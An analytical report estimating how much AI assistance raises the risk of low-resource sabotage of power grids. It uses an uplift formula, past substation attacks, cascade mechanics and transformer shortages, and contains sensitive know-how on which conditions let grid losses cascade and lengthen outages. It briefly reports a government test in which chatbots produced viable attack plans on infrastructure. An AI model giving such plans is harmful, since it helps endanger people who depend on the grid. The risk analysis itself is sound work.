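# How much AI assistance lowers the bar for low-resource attacks on critical infrastructure

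## What the question asks and how added risk is measured

Critical infrastructure is the equipment a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water works and fuel pipelines. States attack it in wartime. Individuals and small groups with little money and no government backing have attacked it too, and were damaging power grids long before chatbots existed. The grid gets most of the attention because water pumps, hospitals and phone networks all run on electricity.

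Two newer technologies could soon make such attacks easier. Some drones can now fly without a person steering them, and chatbots can answer technical questions and draft plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a covert test by the auditors of the US Congress, in which common chatbots produced attack plans that the auditors called viable. But such attacks predate both technologies, so an attacker's use of AI, or a chatbot's willingness to help with a plan, is weak evidence that AI has increased the risk. The added risk is how much more harm small groups do in a year with AI available than they would have done without it.

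Successful sabotage also does not always cause a blackout. ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026) reported that two incidents disrupted power systems in western and eastern Germany at the start of September 2026, and that the authorities were investigating possible sabotage. In the western incident, which police assumed was deliberate, five power plant units dropped off the grid. Their combined capacity was 4.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Yet the grid operator said that supply to consumers was not affected, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026).

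### From the power plant to the home

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage because this wastes less of it. Transmission lines carry it for dozens and sometimes hundreds of miles, according to the US energy laboratory NREL. They end at a substation, where equipment switches electricity between lines. A substation can also raise or lower the voltage, and it holds protection and control equipment, according to the US environmental agency, the EPA. From there, smaller distribution lines take the power into neighbourhoods at a voltage that homes and businesses can use.

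The high-voltage part of the system has built-in slack. Under the N-1 rule, planners must design a grid that keeps running after it loses any single major component, such as a line, transformer or generator. IEEE's overview *Power system security* describes how they check this with software that removes one element at a time from a model of the grid, recalculates where the power would flow, and flags any case where something overloads or customers lose supply. A large grid may have hundreds of cases to test. This slack probably explains how Germany could lose 4.2 gigawatts without a blackout.

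The rule has limits that matter for sabotage. Gjerde and Kjølle (2017), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, point out that it ignores how probable each failure is, so planners guard equally against likely and very unlikely losses. It also covers only one loss at a time, and an attacker may cause several. The rule is less strict in local distribution grids. Germany's grid development plan, the Netzentwicklungsplan, allows some interruptions there if crews can repair them within a set time. In a few sensitive places, the planners are stricter and require the grid to stay secure even if one element fails while another is already shut down for operational reasons.

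Losses beyond what the grid can absorb may cause a cascade, a blackout that grows because each failure overloads other equipment. When a line drops out, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines. If one of those now carries too much, its protective devices disconnect it, and the rest must carry even more. The *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) from NERC, which sets grid standards in North America, describes a cascade as an uncontrolled succession of failures that can start anywhere. Cascades can turn a local outage into a national emergency. In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026), the engineering professor Martin Braun said that deliberate attacks could cause long outages in individual regions of Germany, but that a lasting nationwide blackout would be far harder to bring about.

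### Attackers, uplift and the baseline

A low-resource attacker is a lone person or small group with little money, no state backing and no specialist team. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-grade scale for hacking that runs from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Low-resource attackers belong at or near the bottom. Much of what governments publish about threats to the grid concerns attackers at the top of the scale.

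Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with what the same person can do without it. The comparison is with the same person because existing skill also affects the result. If a trained electrical engineer does something alarming with a chatbot's help, the result mostly reflects the training. Researchers usually isolate the AI's contribution with an uplift study, a controlled trial that gives one group access to the model and withholds it from another.

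The baseline is what the attacker could do without AI, using search engines, books and other people. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) attributes this comparison to Kapoor and colleagues, who argued that analysts should compare a new system's risks with those of existing technology such as web search, because the risks mean little in isolation. AI developers have adopted the idea, though loosely. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The reviewers marked the framework down because it doesn't specify how much uplift counts as material.

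The risk added by AI has to be measured against a fixed baseline of no AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against relying only on a comparison with last year's model, even though attackers already have that model. If each of ten successive models makes an attacker ten percent more effective than the one before, each increase looks small, but the attacker ends up 2.6 times as effective as at the start. For attacks on the grid, the most useful evidence of the baseline is the record from before chatbots.

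### The formula

The standard way to put a number on this multiplies three quantities:

H = N × p × C

- H is the expected harm per year.
- N is the number of attempts per year.
- p is the share of attempts that cause an outage.
- C is the average harm of a success, for instance in customer-hours (customers without power multiplied by the hours they were without it).

Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined terrorism risk in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) as threat times vulnerability times consequence. They gave electrical substations as one of the targets that analysts could compare using this definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the misuse of AI by calculating expected harm with and without AI and taking the difference.

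Suppose AI multiplies N by a, p by b and C by c. Expected harm with AI is then aN × bp × cC, which is abc × H. Taking away the harm that would have happened anyway leaves

added risk = H(abc − 1)

If AI changes nothing, all three multipliers equal 1 and the added risk is zero. Modest changes compound because the three are multiplied together, so raising each by 25% nearly doubles the harm.

A multiplier can also fall below 1. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask their experts to consider that AI may entice less sophisticated people to attempt attacks, which raises a. But if these newcomers are less skilled than the people who would have tried anyway, the average attempt is less likely to succeed and b falls. If attempts double and the success rate halves, expected harm stays the same, so counting only one of these changes gives the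 wrong answer.

The formula fails for an attack that nobody could carry out before, because H is zero and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the harm with and without AI for each route of attack, then adding up the differences, so that a new route contributes its full harm. This is a good reason to calculate the added harm from hacking and physical sabotage separately.

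Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from experts and from language models prompted to act as experts. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm. No single factor consistently drove the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. These results are structured guesses about systems that are now a year old, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Even so, the results make it hard to defend an estimate, at least for hacking, that lets AI change only one of the three factors.

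Even the baseline values of N and p are hard to estimate. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the central data on attacks against the US energy sector rely on self-reporting and record successes rather than attempts. Both values also depend on what counts as an attempt. CSIS counts 62 cyberattacks on the energy sector that investigators have attributed to someone, but it also cites a security firm's estimate of more than 1,160 attempts per week against each US energy or utility organisation in 2024. Counting every automated probe as an attempt makes N very large and p very small. Their product, outages per year, is the same under either definition and is the most reliable figure in the record.

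### Detection, rare disasters and speed

Police sometimes arrest a would-be attacker who is still preparing, and the formula has no separate term for this. RAND treats intelligence and going after attackers as ways to reduce the threat, which corresponds to N, and surveillance and detection as ways to reduce vulnerability, which corresponds to p. For small groups, it is cleaner to count an attempt from the first concrete preparation and include detection in p, so that a foiled plot counts as a failed attempt. If N covered only the attacks that went ahead, foiled plots would not be counted, p would look far too high, and the formula could not show whether AI changes the odds of getting caught. AI might raise or lower those odds. It could raise them, for example, when someone types a plan into a monitored chatbot and so reveals it to a company.

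The C in the formula is an average, so it can hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. A region that loses 10,000 customer-hours to sabotage every year has the same average yearly harm as one that loses nothing for ninety-nine years and a million customer-hours in the hundredth. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to "probability times consequence" for this reason. They held that risk is the whole curve, meaning the chance of exceeding each level of damage, and that a single number cannot replace it. RAND conceded the point about rare and extreme events but used the average anyway, because with so little history any estimate of the extremes depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Both positions seem right, so an estimate of H needs to be accompanied by a separate judgement, even a rough one, about the chance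 of a very large cascade.

A chatbot that cuts two weeks of reading to an afternoon saves an attacker time but does not necessarily make the attack more likely to work. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so p is the product of the chances of passing each one. Perfecting one phase can therefore multiply p by at most 1 divided by the old chance of passing it. Flawless planning would raise p by at most about 11 percent if nine in ten would-be attackers already plan well enough, but could raise it tenfold if only one in ten do. The real gain is likely to be smaller than this maximum, since people who needed help with the plan will often struggle with later phases.

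Murray and colleagues call these effects capability uplift (better attacks) and throughput uplift (more attacks). Saved time mainly contributes to throughput uplift. It raises *a* if people who would have given up now carry on, or if the same person tries more often. Extra attempts matter a great deal in online fraud, where a criminal can send another thousand messages the next day. They probably matter less in physical sabotage, where the attacker may be arrested after one try.

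### Planning advice, drones and hacking

AI could help a low-resource attacker in three quite different ways, and evidence about one does not carry over well to the others.

Planning advice is text from a chatbot. It can bring in people who would not have known where to start, and it can improve the phases of an attack that depend on information. The person still has to do everything else, including the parts that require tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that written instructions do not convey. GAO tested only planning advice.

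Autonomy in drones replaces some of the pilot's skill with software. It affects carrying out an attack more than planning one, and it could matter to someone who never uses a chatbot. CSIS describes drones as a threat that utilities find difficult to counter. But a person can already fly an ordinary drone by hand, so the baseline includes that ability and the uplift is only what autonomy adds to it.

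With hacking, an AI system can carry out steps itself instead of describing them, and an attacker can easily repeat a failed attempt from far away. Throughput therefore matters more than it does in physical sabotage. But to cut anyone's power, an intruder who has broken into a utility's network normally still has to reach the operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. CSIS notes that Chinese state hackers have got into US energy systems without causing outages. Attacks on office computers can also disrupt supply, however. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's office computers, and the company itself shut the pipeline for five days to contain the damage, which disrupted about 45 percent of the fuel supply to the US East Coast.

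## What lone attackers and small groups have done to power grids

No customer in North America had lost power to a known cyberattack by December 2025, according to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), given to the US Congress by the head of E-ISAC, the centre through which the continent's electricity companies share threat information. Physical attacks have caused blackouts there, though Ball described their effects so far as localised. The baseline for attacks on the grid therefore comes almost entirely from physical sabotage.

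### Attacks in the United States and Canada

The best-known attack on the American grid took place in April 2013, when intruders damaged a substation at Metcalf, near San Jose, California. Repairs took almost a month and cost more than $15 million, but the utility rerouted power around the damage and there was no significant blackout. The authorities have never announced an arrest, and the number of attackers is still unknown. In 2015 an official at the Department of Homeland Security said there was some indication that an insider was responsible. If so, the attack is weak evidence of what an outsider could do, with or without AI assistance.

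An attack in Moore County, North Carolina, on 3 December 2022 left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for four days. The county declared a state of emergency and imposed a night-time curfew. The state's medical examiner later ruled that the death of an 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine was a homicide. Two years after the attack, the police had arrested nobody, and the motive and number of attackers were still unknown.

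Three weeks later, on Christmas Day, two men damaged four substations in Pierce County, Washington. About 15,000 customers lost power, most of them for less than a day, and prosecutors put the damage at $3 million or more. Federal agents arrested both men within a week. One told investigators that they had cut the power so they could burgle a local business. Both pleaded guilty, and one was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The case is good evidence of how little an attacker needs, because the men had no political cause and no interest in the grid itself.

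SDM's *How Utilities Are Addressing Today's Cyber & Physical Security Threats*, a security industry column, said the December 2022 attacks were unique in how much damage they did but not unusual in themselves. It quoted the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, as saying that physical attacks on substations had escalated over the previous few years.

Several older cases ended in court, and they show that one person can be enough:

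- In Arkansas, a man acting alone attacked the grid three times in 2013. The last attack cut off about 9,000 customers. A federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.
- In Quebec, one man cut power to about 188,000 customers in December 2014 and cost the utility tens of millions of dollars. He received seven years.
- In Utah, one man blacked out about 13,000 customers for up to eight hours in September 2016. He received eight years.

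The Quebec outage affected four times as many customers as the Moore County outage but ended far sooner. All three attacks happened years before anyone could ask a chatbot for advice, so they belong in the no-AI baseline without qualification.

### Attacks in Germany and France

Sabotage has recently caused more large outages in Europe than in the United States. Ball mentions attacks in France on 24 and 25 May 2025 that two anarchist groups claimed. The first day's damage cut power to about 160,000 homes around Cannes, though they had it back by the end of the afternoon.

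Berlin's outages lasted much longer. IamExpat's *Police investigate power cut affecting 40.000 people in Reutlingen* reports that an attack in September 2025 left around 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses in the city without power. Reconnecting the last of them took about two and a half days. The European Conservative's *Berlin Police Raid Left-Wing Extremists Over Power Grid Attack* reports that around 500 officers searched 17 properties in four German states more than six months after the attack they were investigating, apparently the one in September.

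The second Berlin blackout began on 3 January 2026. It affected about 45,000 households according to DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026), while IamExpat reports 40,000 households and 2,000 businesses. *Environmental Activism or Terrorism?* (Toso, 2026) found that some customers had no electricity for five consecutive days. Emergency services, the army and charities helped people, including care home residents, reach heated accommodation, according to DW. A far-left group called Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") claimed responsibility. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation for suspected offences including membership in a terrorist organisation and sabotage. The number of attackers is not publicly known.

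Vulkangruppe had also claimed an attack in March 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's car factory outside Berlin for about a week. Tesla estimated its losses at hundreds of millions of euros. The factory counts as only one customer when outages are measured in customer-hours, so that measure leaves out nearly all of the harm.

In June 2026, about 40,000 people lost power in the middle of the night in Reutlingen, a city of just over 100,000 in southern Germany. The utility restored power to around half of them within hours, according to Newswav's *Arson suspected in power outage in western German city*. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the outage was probably deliberate, but the state police had not named any suspects or a motive when IamExpat reported on the case.

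### The September 2026 attacks and the suspect

The attacks of 1 September 2026 disrupted far more generating capacity than any of these, but no household lost power, and police and the grid operator both told Reuters (2026) that the electricity supply was unaffected. *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (Wehrmann, 2026) reported that one power plant unit shut down in eastern Germany. In the west, five units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts dropped off the grid at about eight in the evening, though their owner, RWE (2026), said they were producing only about 3 gigawatts at the time. RWE expected two of the units back the next morning, a third later that day and the last two by the weekend.

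Officials in both states said at first that they could not exclude a foreign power, which was reasonable because Germany had just blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport on 4 August. The assessment changed within three days. On 4 September, Dobrindt said investigators believed a single activist linked to climate extremism was responsible (ABC News, *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search*, 2026). Police arrested a 48-year-old man in western Germany on 8 September. Investigators had found several letters that claimed responsibility and described the attacks as part of the fight against fossil fuels.

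Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026) reported on 10 September that federal prosecutors were taking over the case because of the scale of the attacks, and that the 48-year-old had claimed responsibility. They are investigating "constitutional sabotage" under section 88 of the German criminal code and do not allege that a foreign state directed him, according to Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026). Section 88 covers people who disrupt public utilities to harm the state or its constitutional order, and explicitly includes those who act alone. In early October a judge at the Federal Court of Justice put an arrest warrant against him into effect, dpa-AFX's *Sabotage am Stromnetz* (2026) reported. The warrant allows the authorities to hold him before trial but does not establish his guilt.

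If the allegations are true, this case is the clearest recent example of what a low-resource attacker can and cannot do. ABC News reports that the man is also alleged to have attempted attacks at several other places in three German states. That would mean one person made a series of attempts over about a week, forced six power plant units offline and set off a national search, without cutting power to any consumers.

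The case also shows that a first guess about the attacker can be badly wrong. An analyst coding the incidents on 2 September might well have classified them as state sabotage. If the police had never found a suspect, that classification might have remained, and the count of attacks by low-resource attackers would have been too low.

### How many incidents the official counts contain

The American statistics are a poor measure of sabotage because they combine quite different events. Three kinds of incident matter here:

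- **Theft** is taking something of value, usually metal. Any outage is a side effect.
- **Vandalism** is deliberate damage without a clear aim of cutting off customers.
- **Sabotage** is damage meant to disrupt the supply of electricity.

A utility that finds a broken fence often cannot tell what kind of incident occurred. Even a solved case can be hard to classify. The Pierce County attackers wanted money, as thieves do, but they cut the power on purpose, so their attack counts as sabotage here.

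The US Department of Energy has the narrower of the two national counts, based on incidents that utilities must report when they meet set criteria. Tripwire, a security company, gives the department's total as 163 direct physical attacks in what appears to be 2022, up 77 percent, which implies about 92 the year before. *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024) counted a record 185 reports in the department's data for 2023. It describes these as "mostly physical attacks or threats", so 185 overstates the number of actual attacks, and overstates the number of attempts to cause a blackout even more.

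The steepest rise in reports came in 2022 and was almost complete when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November of that year, so chatbots can't have caused it. Anyone who attributes a later increase to AI would first need to explain why reports were already rising this fast.

E-ISAC's count is much larger because it also includes minor incidents. Its officials said in 2024 that it had received about 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and other physical incidents for 2023, and that about 3 percent (roughly 84) had caused an outage or some other effect on the grid. The number that cut off customers must be lower, since the 84 include incidents that customers never noticed. Some were presumably thefts that went wrong.

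These reports are also voluntary, so the total depends on how willing companies are to report minor incidents. Ball told Congress that E-ISAC's members cover more than 85 percent of the electricity meters in North America and can share information anonymously. This anonymity encourages companies to be open.

A larger figure, about 3,500 US breaches in 2025, has also circulated. It can hardly come from the Energy Department's series, which has never been near that size, but it would fit E-ISAC's broader count. If it does come from E-ISAC, it probably includes Canada. The original source does not appear to be public. Ball gave no annual total in his December 2025 testimony. E-ISAC has a report on the 2024 and 2025 incidents that affected the grid, but WaterISAC's listing for it, *E-ISAC Physical Security Report* (2026), carries a marking that bars recipients from sharing it outside their own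 organisations. Until someone publishes a breakdown, the 3,500 is best read as a count of security incidents of every kind. If E-ISAC's 3 percent still held, about 105 of them would have affected the grid at all.

German figures have a similar problem. The news service Clean Energy Wire reported in February 2026 that police had recorded hundreds of acts of sabotage against critical infrastructure. That total includes sectors other than energy, and only a few of the attacks caused blackouts that the national press covered.

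### What the cases imply for the formula

The frequency of attempts, N, depends heavily on which of these events count. Low-resource attackers probably try to black out an area in the United States between a few and a few dozen times a year, so neither 185 nor 2,800 is a sensible value for N. This estimate is a guess, but the public cases do not support a much higher number, and the restricted cases would have to be very different from the public ones to change it.

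The success rate, p, is even harder to estimate. E-ISAC's 3 percent is too low for sabotage because its denominator includes many thieves and trespassers who never meant to cut anyone's power. A rate based only on the attacks described above would be much too high, because blackouts make the news and failed attempts often do not, and because foiled plots also belong in the denominator.

The harm per success, C, is easier to bound. In customer-hours, it is at most the number of customers who lost power multiplied by the longest outage any of them had. The real figure is lower in each case because crews reconnect people gradually.

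| Attack | Customers cut off | Longest outage | Ceiling in customer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, April 2013 | No significant outage | None | Near zero |
| Utah, September 2016 | 13,000 | 8 hours | 0.1 million |
| Moore County, December 2022 | 45,000 | 4 days | 4.3 million |
| Pierce County, December 2022 | 15,000 | About 1 day | 0.4 million |
| Cannes area, May 2025 | 160,000 | About 7 hours | 1.1 million |
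| Berlin, September 2025 | 50,000 | 2.5 days | 3.0 million |
| Berlin, January 2026 | 45,000 | 5 days | 5.4 million |
| Germany, September 2026 | None | None | Zero |

The duration of an outage matters at least as much as its reach. The Cannes attack cut off more than three times as many customers as either Berlin attack but did less harm on this measure because the outage was shorter. An attacker with AI assistance could therefore increase C either by cutting off more people or by making the damage slower to repair. An estimate based only on the number of customers would miss the effect of slower repairs.

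The average American electricity customer went without power for about five and a half hours in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Over roughly 155 million customers, that is about 850 million customer-hours. The Moore County attack, the worst sabotage of that year, caused at most half a percent of that total, far less than storms did.

Unlike in the United States, small groups are already a noticeable cause of lost power in Germany, where the grid is much more reliable. The federal regulator puts unplanned outages at about 12 minutes per customer in a normal year, or some 10 million customer-hours across around 50 million connections. The January attack on Berlin may have added up to 5 million customer-hours in five days.

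Large, long outages from attacks have also been more frequent in Germany recently. Of the American attacks described here, which span 2013 to 2022, only the one in Moore County cut off tens of thousands of people for days. The list omits many smaller incidents, but another attack on that scale would have been hard to miss. Germany had two such outages within four months, followed by the shorter one in Reutlingen. Politics probably explains more of this difference than technology does, since Vulkangruppe was active long before chatbots. But the recent German attacks happened when anyone could use a chatbot, so they are a less reliable baseline for attacks without AI than the older American cases.

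Nobody has been publicly identified as responsible for the Metcalf or Moore County attacks, and the Berlin and Reutlingen investigations have produced no reported convictions. Without a suspect, investigators cannot establish whether an attacker had specialist training, worked with others or received help from a state. They also cannot examine the attacker's devices to find out whether a chatbot was used. Evidence about AI use therefore comes mostly from attackers who were caught, and they may differ from those who were not.

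## How far the loss of one site spreads through a grid

The North American, German and French attacks described so far each cut off fewer than 200,000 customers, usually for hours or days. Some official warnings about the American grid describe the whole country losing power for months. One event of that size would do more harm than all of those attacks combined, so any estimate of C, the average harm of a successful attack, depends heavily on whether a small group could cause one.

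C combines the number of customers who lose power with how long they go without it. The number depends on whether the rest of the grid can take over the power the damaged site was carrying, while the duration depends mostly on what broke and how quickly crews can replace or bypass it.

A cascade can reach tens of millions of people, but it leaves most equipment intact, so power usually returns within hours or days. The Northeast Blackout of 2003 affected about 55 million people in eight US states and Canada, most of whom had power again within two days. On 28 April 2025 a voltage problem blacked out nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and almost everyone had electricity by the next morning. Neither was an attack, but sabotage can also start a cascade. In January 2015 militants damaged a transmission line in Pakistan, where the grid was already short of power, and about 80 percent of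 the country lost electricity. The Berlin sabotage of January 2026 reached far fewer people, but the outage ran into a fifth day because crews had to repair physical damage.

Even a short cascade does enormous harm. The 2003 blackout caused roughly half a billion customer-hours of lost power, about a hundred times the upper estimate for Berlin, assuming two and a half people per connection and one day without power for each connection. A blackout lasting months would do even more harm, but it would require both a cascade and the destruction of equipment that is slow to replace.

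### A worked example of the N-1 rule

Suppose three identical lines supply a city that uses 180 units of power, and each line can carry 100. With all three working, each carries 60. The N-1 rule requires the city to keep its supply after losing any one line.

| Lines working | Load on each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | The city has full supply |
| 2 | 90 | The city has full supply |
| 1 | 180 | The last line is 80 percent over its limit and disconnects |

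The rule therefore caps the load at the 200 units that two lines can carry. If the city's demand grew to 210, losing one line would leave 105 on each of the other two, so the planners would have to build another line or find power inside the city.

Load shedding can prevent the outcome in the last row of the table. If automatic equipment disconnects 80 units' worth of customers within seconds, the remaining line carries 100 units and more than half the city keeps its power. If that protection is missing or fails, customers representing all 180 units lose power.

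The effect of losing lines also depends on demand. At night, when the city might use only 90 units, one line could supply all of that, and no one would lose power if the other two failed.

Several simultaneous losses are much worse than the same losses spread over days, mainly because operators have no time to adjust between them. After the first line fails, operators can start a power plant inside the city and reduce the total flow on the two remaining lines to 100. If a second line then fails, the third can carry the full 100.

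Real grids have thousands of lines of different sizes, and power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot simply choose which lines it takes. Two losses that would each be harmless alone can therefore overload a third line some distance away. If the lines around it were already close to their limits, a cascade begins. Craig (2013), in Columbia University's magazine, points out that the rerouting that normally keeps the lights on may also cause the grid to fail.

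As lines drop out, the grid can split into islands. Some islands then have too little generation for their customers and others too much, so automatic controls disconnect customers or shut down plants until supply and demand match. The cascade stops when every island is balanced and has no overloaded equipment. This may take one step or a hundred, so the size of the first loss is a poor predictor of the size of the blackout.

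### Why a map of the grid is not enough

Researchers have often tried to study how far a loss spreads with models that include only which points in the grid connect to which. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) tested whether that information is enough. Two earlier papers had used similar data and reached opposite conclusions about which losses do the most damage. Such research had also attracted attention from the US government and the press.

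Hines and colleagues simulated removing up to ten connection points from each of 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States, and from a standard test network. Two of their three measures of damage used only the network's shape. These were the average distance between points and the share of power plants that a typical point could still reach. The third was the amount of demand that went unserved, which they calculated with a power-flow model. After each failure, the model recalculated the flow on every line and disconnected the overloaded ones, repeating this until the cascade ended.

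Averaged over many simulations, the three measures showed similar trends. Deliberately chosen losses did more damage than random ones on all three. In single simulations, however, the measures agreed only weakly. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.48, so the network's shape accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in that size. For random failures, the correlation was only 0.21. Many simulations that lost fewer than 10 percent of the connections to power plants still ended in very large blackouts.

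Models that use only the grid's shape go wrong because many of them assume that a failed point's load moves to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, a neighbour may carry no power after the failure while a line elsewhere takes the extra load. Lost connections therefore roughly predict the smallest blackout that could follow, but not how far the cascade will spread.

The power-flow model was also simplified. It approximated the physics with linear equations, and Hines and colleagues had to adjust some line limits and the balance of supply and demand before they could run it. Its blackout sizes are therefore less reliable than the comparison between methods, which only requires the model to be more realistic than a map.

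A chatbot can help someone read a grid map, but the map is a weak guide to the outcome, and better reasoning does not make up for missing data on power flows. Hines and colleagues obtained their data through a federal process that controls access to sensitive grid information, and even then the locations had been removed. An attacker who relies on public maps may do more damage than one who picks targets at random, but probably can't predict a cascade.

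### The warnings of a national blackout

The National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012) announced the best-known expert assessment. A committee of engineers, former utility executives and regulators finished it in 2007, but the Department of Homeland Security, which funded the work, classified all of it for five years. The committee concluded that terrorists could black out large regions for weeks or months and do far more damage to the system than a hurricane. Its chair, Granger Morgan, said the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Market reforms in the 1990s contributed to the risk by leading companies to use the transmission network in ways it was not designed for, which left many parts heavily loaded and vulnerable to multiple failures.

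The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) distinguishes five types of people and groups that might attack the grid. The committee was most concerned about a terrorist group with significant capabilities and resources that wants to kill many people or cause widespread harm. Morgan's estimate also assumed a "systematically designed and executed" attack. Neither conclusion applies to low-resource attackers without a further argument that they could carry out such an attack.

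The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a later committee report requested by Congress, described the attacks on the American grid up to then as minor. But it called large-scale physical destruction by terrorists a real danger and said that some attacks could disrupt operations for weeks or months. It also said that nobody can completely prevent large outages, and it devoted a chapter to preparing for long blackouts and shortening them. Both assessments are expert judgements about what is possible. They give good reason to take a long regional blackout seriously, but they provide no probability for the formula.

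The most alarming claim came from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate transmission system. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) describes how the claim arose. In early 2013, FERC's chairman told his staff to identify critical substations and simulate their loss. After a first briefing in March, he asked for scenarios in which the national grid would collapse, and the staff supplied them in April.

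The claim became public in March 2014 through the Wall Street Journal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015), the newspaper reported that FERC had identified 30 critical substations, and that losing various combinations of nine of them in a coordinated attack blacked out the whole country for an extended time in the simulation. FERC had not released the results or the details of the method. In August 2026 a New York Times article revived the warning as the threat of an 18-month blackout, and Shonkwiler (2026) had responded by 3 September in *An 18-Month Blackout and Other Horrors*.

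FERC's staff did use a power-flow model, so the objection to shape-only models does not apply. The trouble lies in the assumptions. Energy Department officials who reviewed the analysis in 2014 wrote that it assumed:

- peak output at all the power stations involved
- the failure of every safety system that exists to prevent such a collapse
- the complete loss of each substation, with no ability to restore it

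The officials called these assumptions "highly unlikely". They wrote that even if the assumptions held, the grid would break into "islands of power" for an unspecified time rather than lose power completely. On that reading, the analysis does not support the claim that a blackout would be total or last 18 months.

This criticism is serious, but it came from officials who were deciding whether to classify the analysis, not from a neutral technical review. Government experts believed that classifying it would stop FERC from sharing it with the utilities that needed to act on it. Two of the department's own experts first thought the material might be classified, but changed their minds after FERC's staff supplied more information. By then the staff had described their scenarios as hypothetical, and the Inspector General concluded that they had discredited their own results, intentionally or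 not.

The chairman had asked for scenarios that would bring the grid down. Such a search can show that a dangerous combination exists in a model, but not how likely anyone is to carry it out. A group with an even chance of success at each of nine sites, independent of the others, would succeed at all nine about once in 500 tries. A low-resource group would probably do worse, since an arrest at one site ends the attempt at the rest. The mainland United States also has three large grids with only weak links between them, so a nationwide blackout would require all three to collapse.

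The Congressional Research Service treated the risk as unresolved. It noted wide agreement that a successful attack on several large transformers could be catastrophic, but added that the most serious attacks could require operational information and some sophistication. AI might supply some of the sophistication. People disagree about how much of the information attackers could get. FERC's former chairman said the analysis was unclassified because it came from public sources, while his staff feared that it could help terrorists.

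The engineering professor Martin Braun told The Insider in September 2026 that there is no scientifically meaningful threshold, whether in megawatts, number of substations or share of generating capacity, beyond which the German system would automatically collapse. The outcome depends on which elements fail, whether they fail together and how the grid is operating at that moment. In the worked example, losing two lines is harmless at night but disastrous in the evening.

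Braun thinks a long national blackout would be far harder to cause than a regional one because several failures would have to coincide, and the remaining grid, the operators and the protection systems would all have to fail to contain them. This is one expert's judgement, not the result of a published simulation. It fits the recent German record, in which sabotage has caused long local blackouts but no national one. It is also compatible with FERC's result if losing nine substations would bring down the grid only in the worst case, under particular conditions.

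A low-resource attacker on the American or German grid could realistically cause, at most, a regional blackout lasting days. A national blackout lasting months is a remote possibility but hard to rule out. An average for C should be based mainly on the regional case, because nobody has published a sound basis for estimating the probability of the national one.

### Spare transformers and restoration

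How long a regional blackout lasts depends partly on large power transformers, which change the voltage at the high-voltage end of the grid. They make up less than 3 percent of the transformers in American substations but carry at least 60 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service. The largest weigh around 400 tons. Manufacturers build most of them to order, with an average of about 1.3 units per design (Pereira 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so a utility often cannot use a neighbouring utility's transformer as a replacement.

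Replacement transformers now take much longer to arrive. In 2010 a large transformer took 5 to 12 months from an American manufacturer and 6 to 16 months from a foreign one. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft from a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, put the wait for a transformer at roughly two to four years, and one American factory quoted five years. Average waits across the industry rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024.

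By the second quarter of 2025, the average wait for delivery was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie survey figures in Power Magazine. The consultancy estimated that American supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand that year. Its *Mind the gap* reports that the wait for the power-plant units has eased slightly, to 143 weeks, but warns that tariffs could undo this. The shortage comes mainly from growing demand, which has more than doubled for substation power transformers since 2019 as companies build data centres, connect new power plants and modernise the grid.

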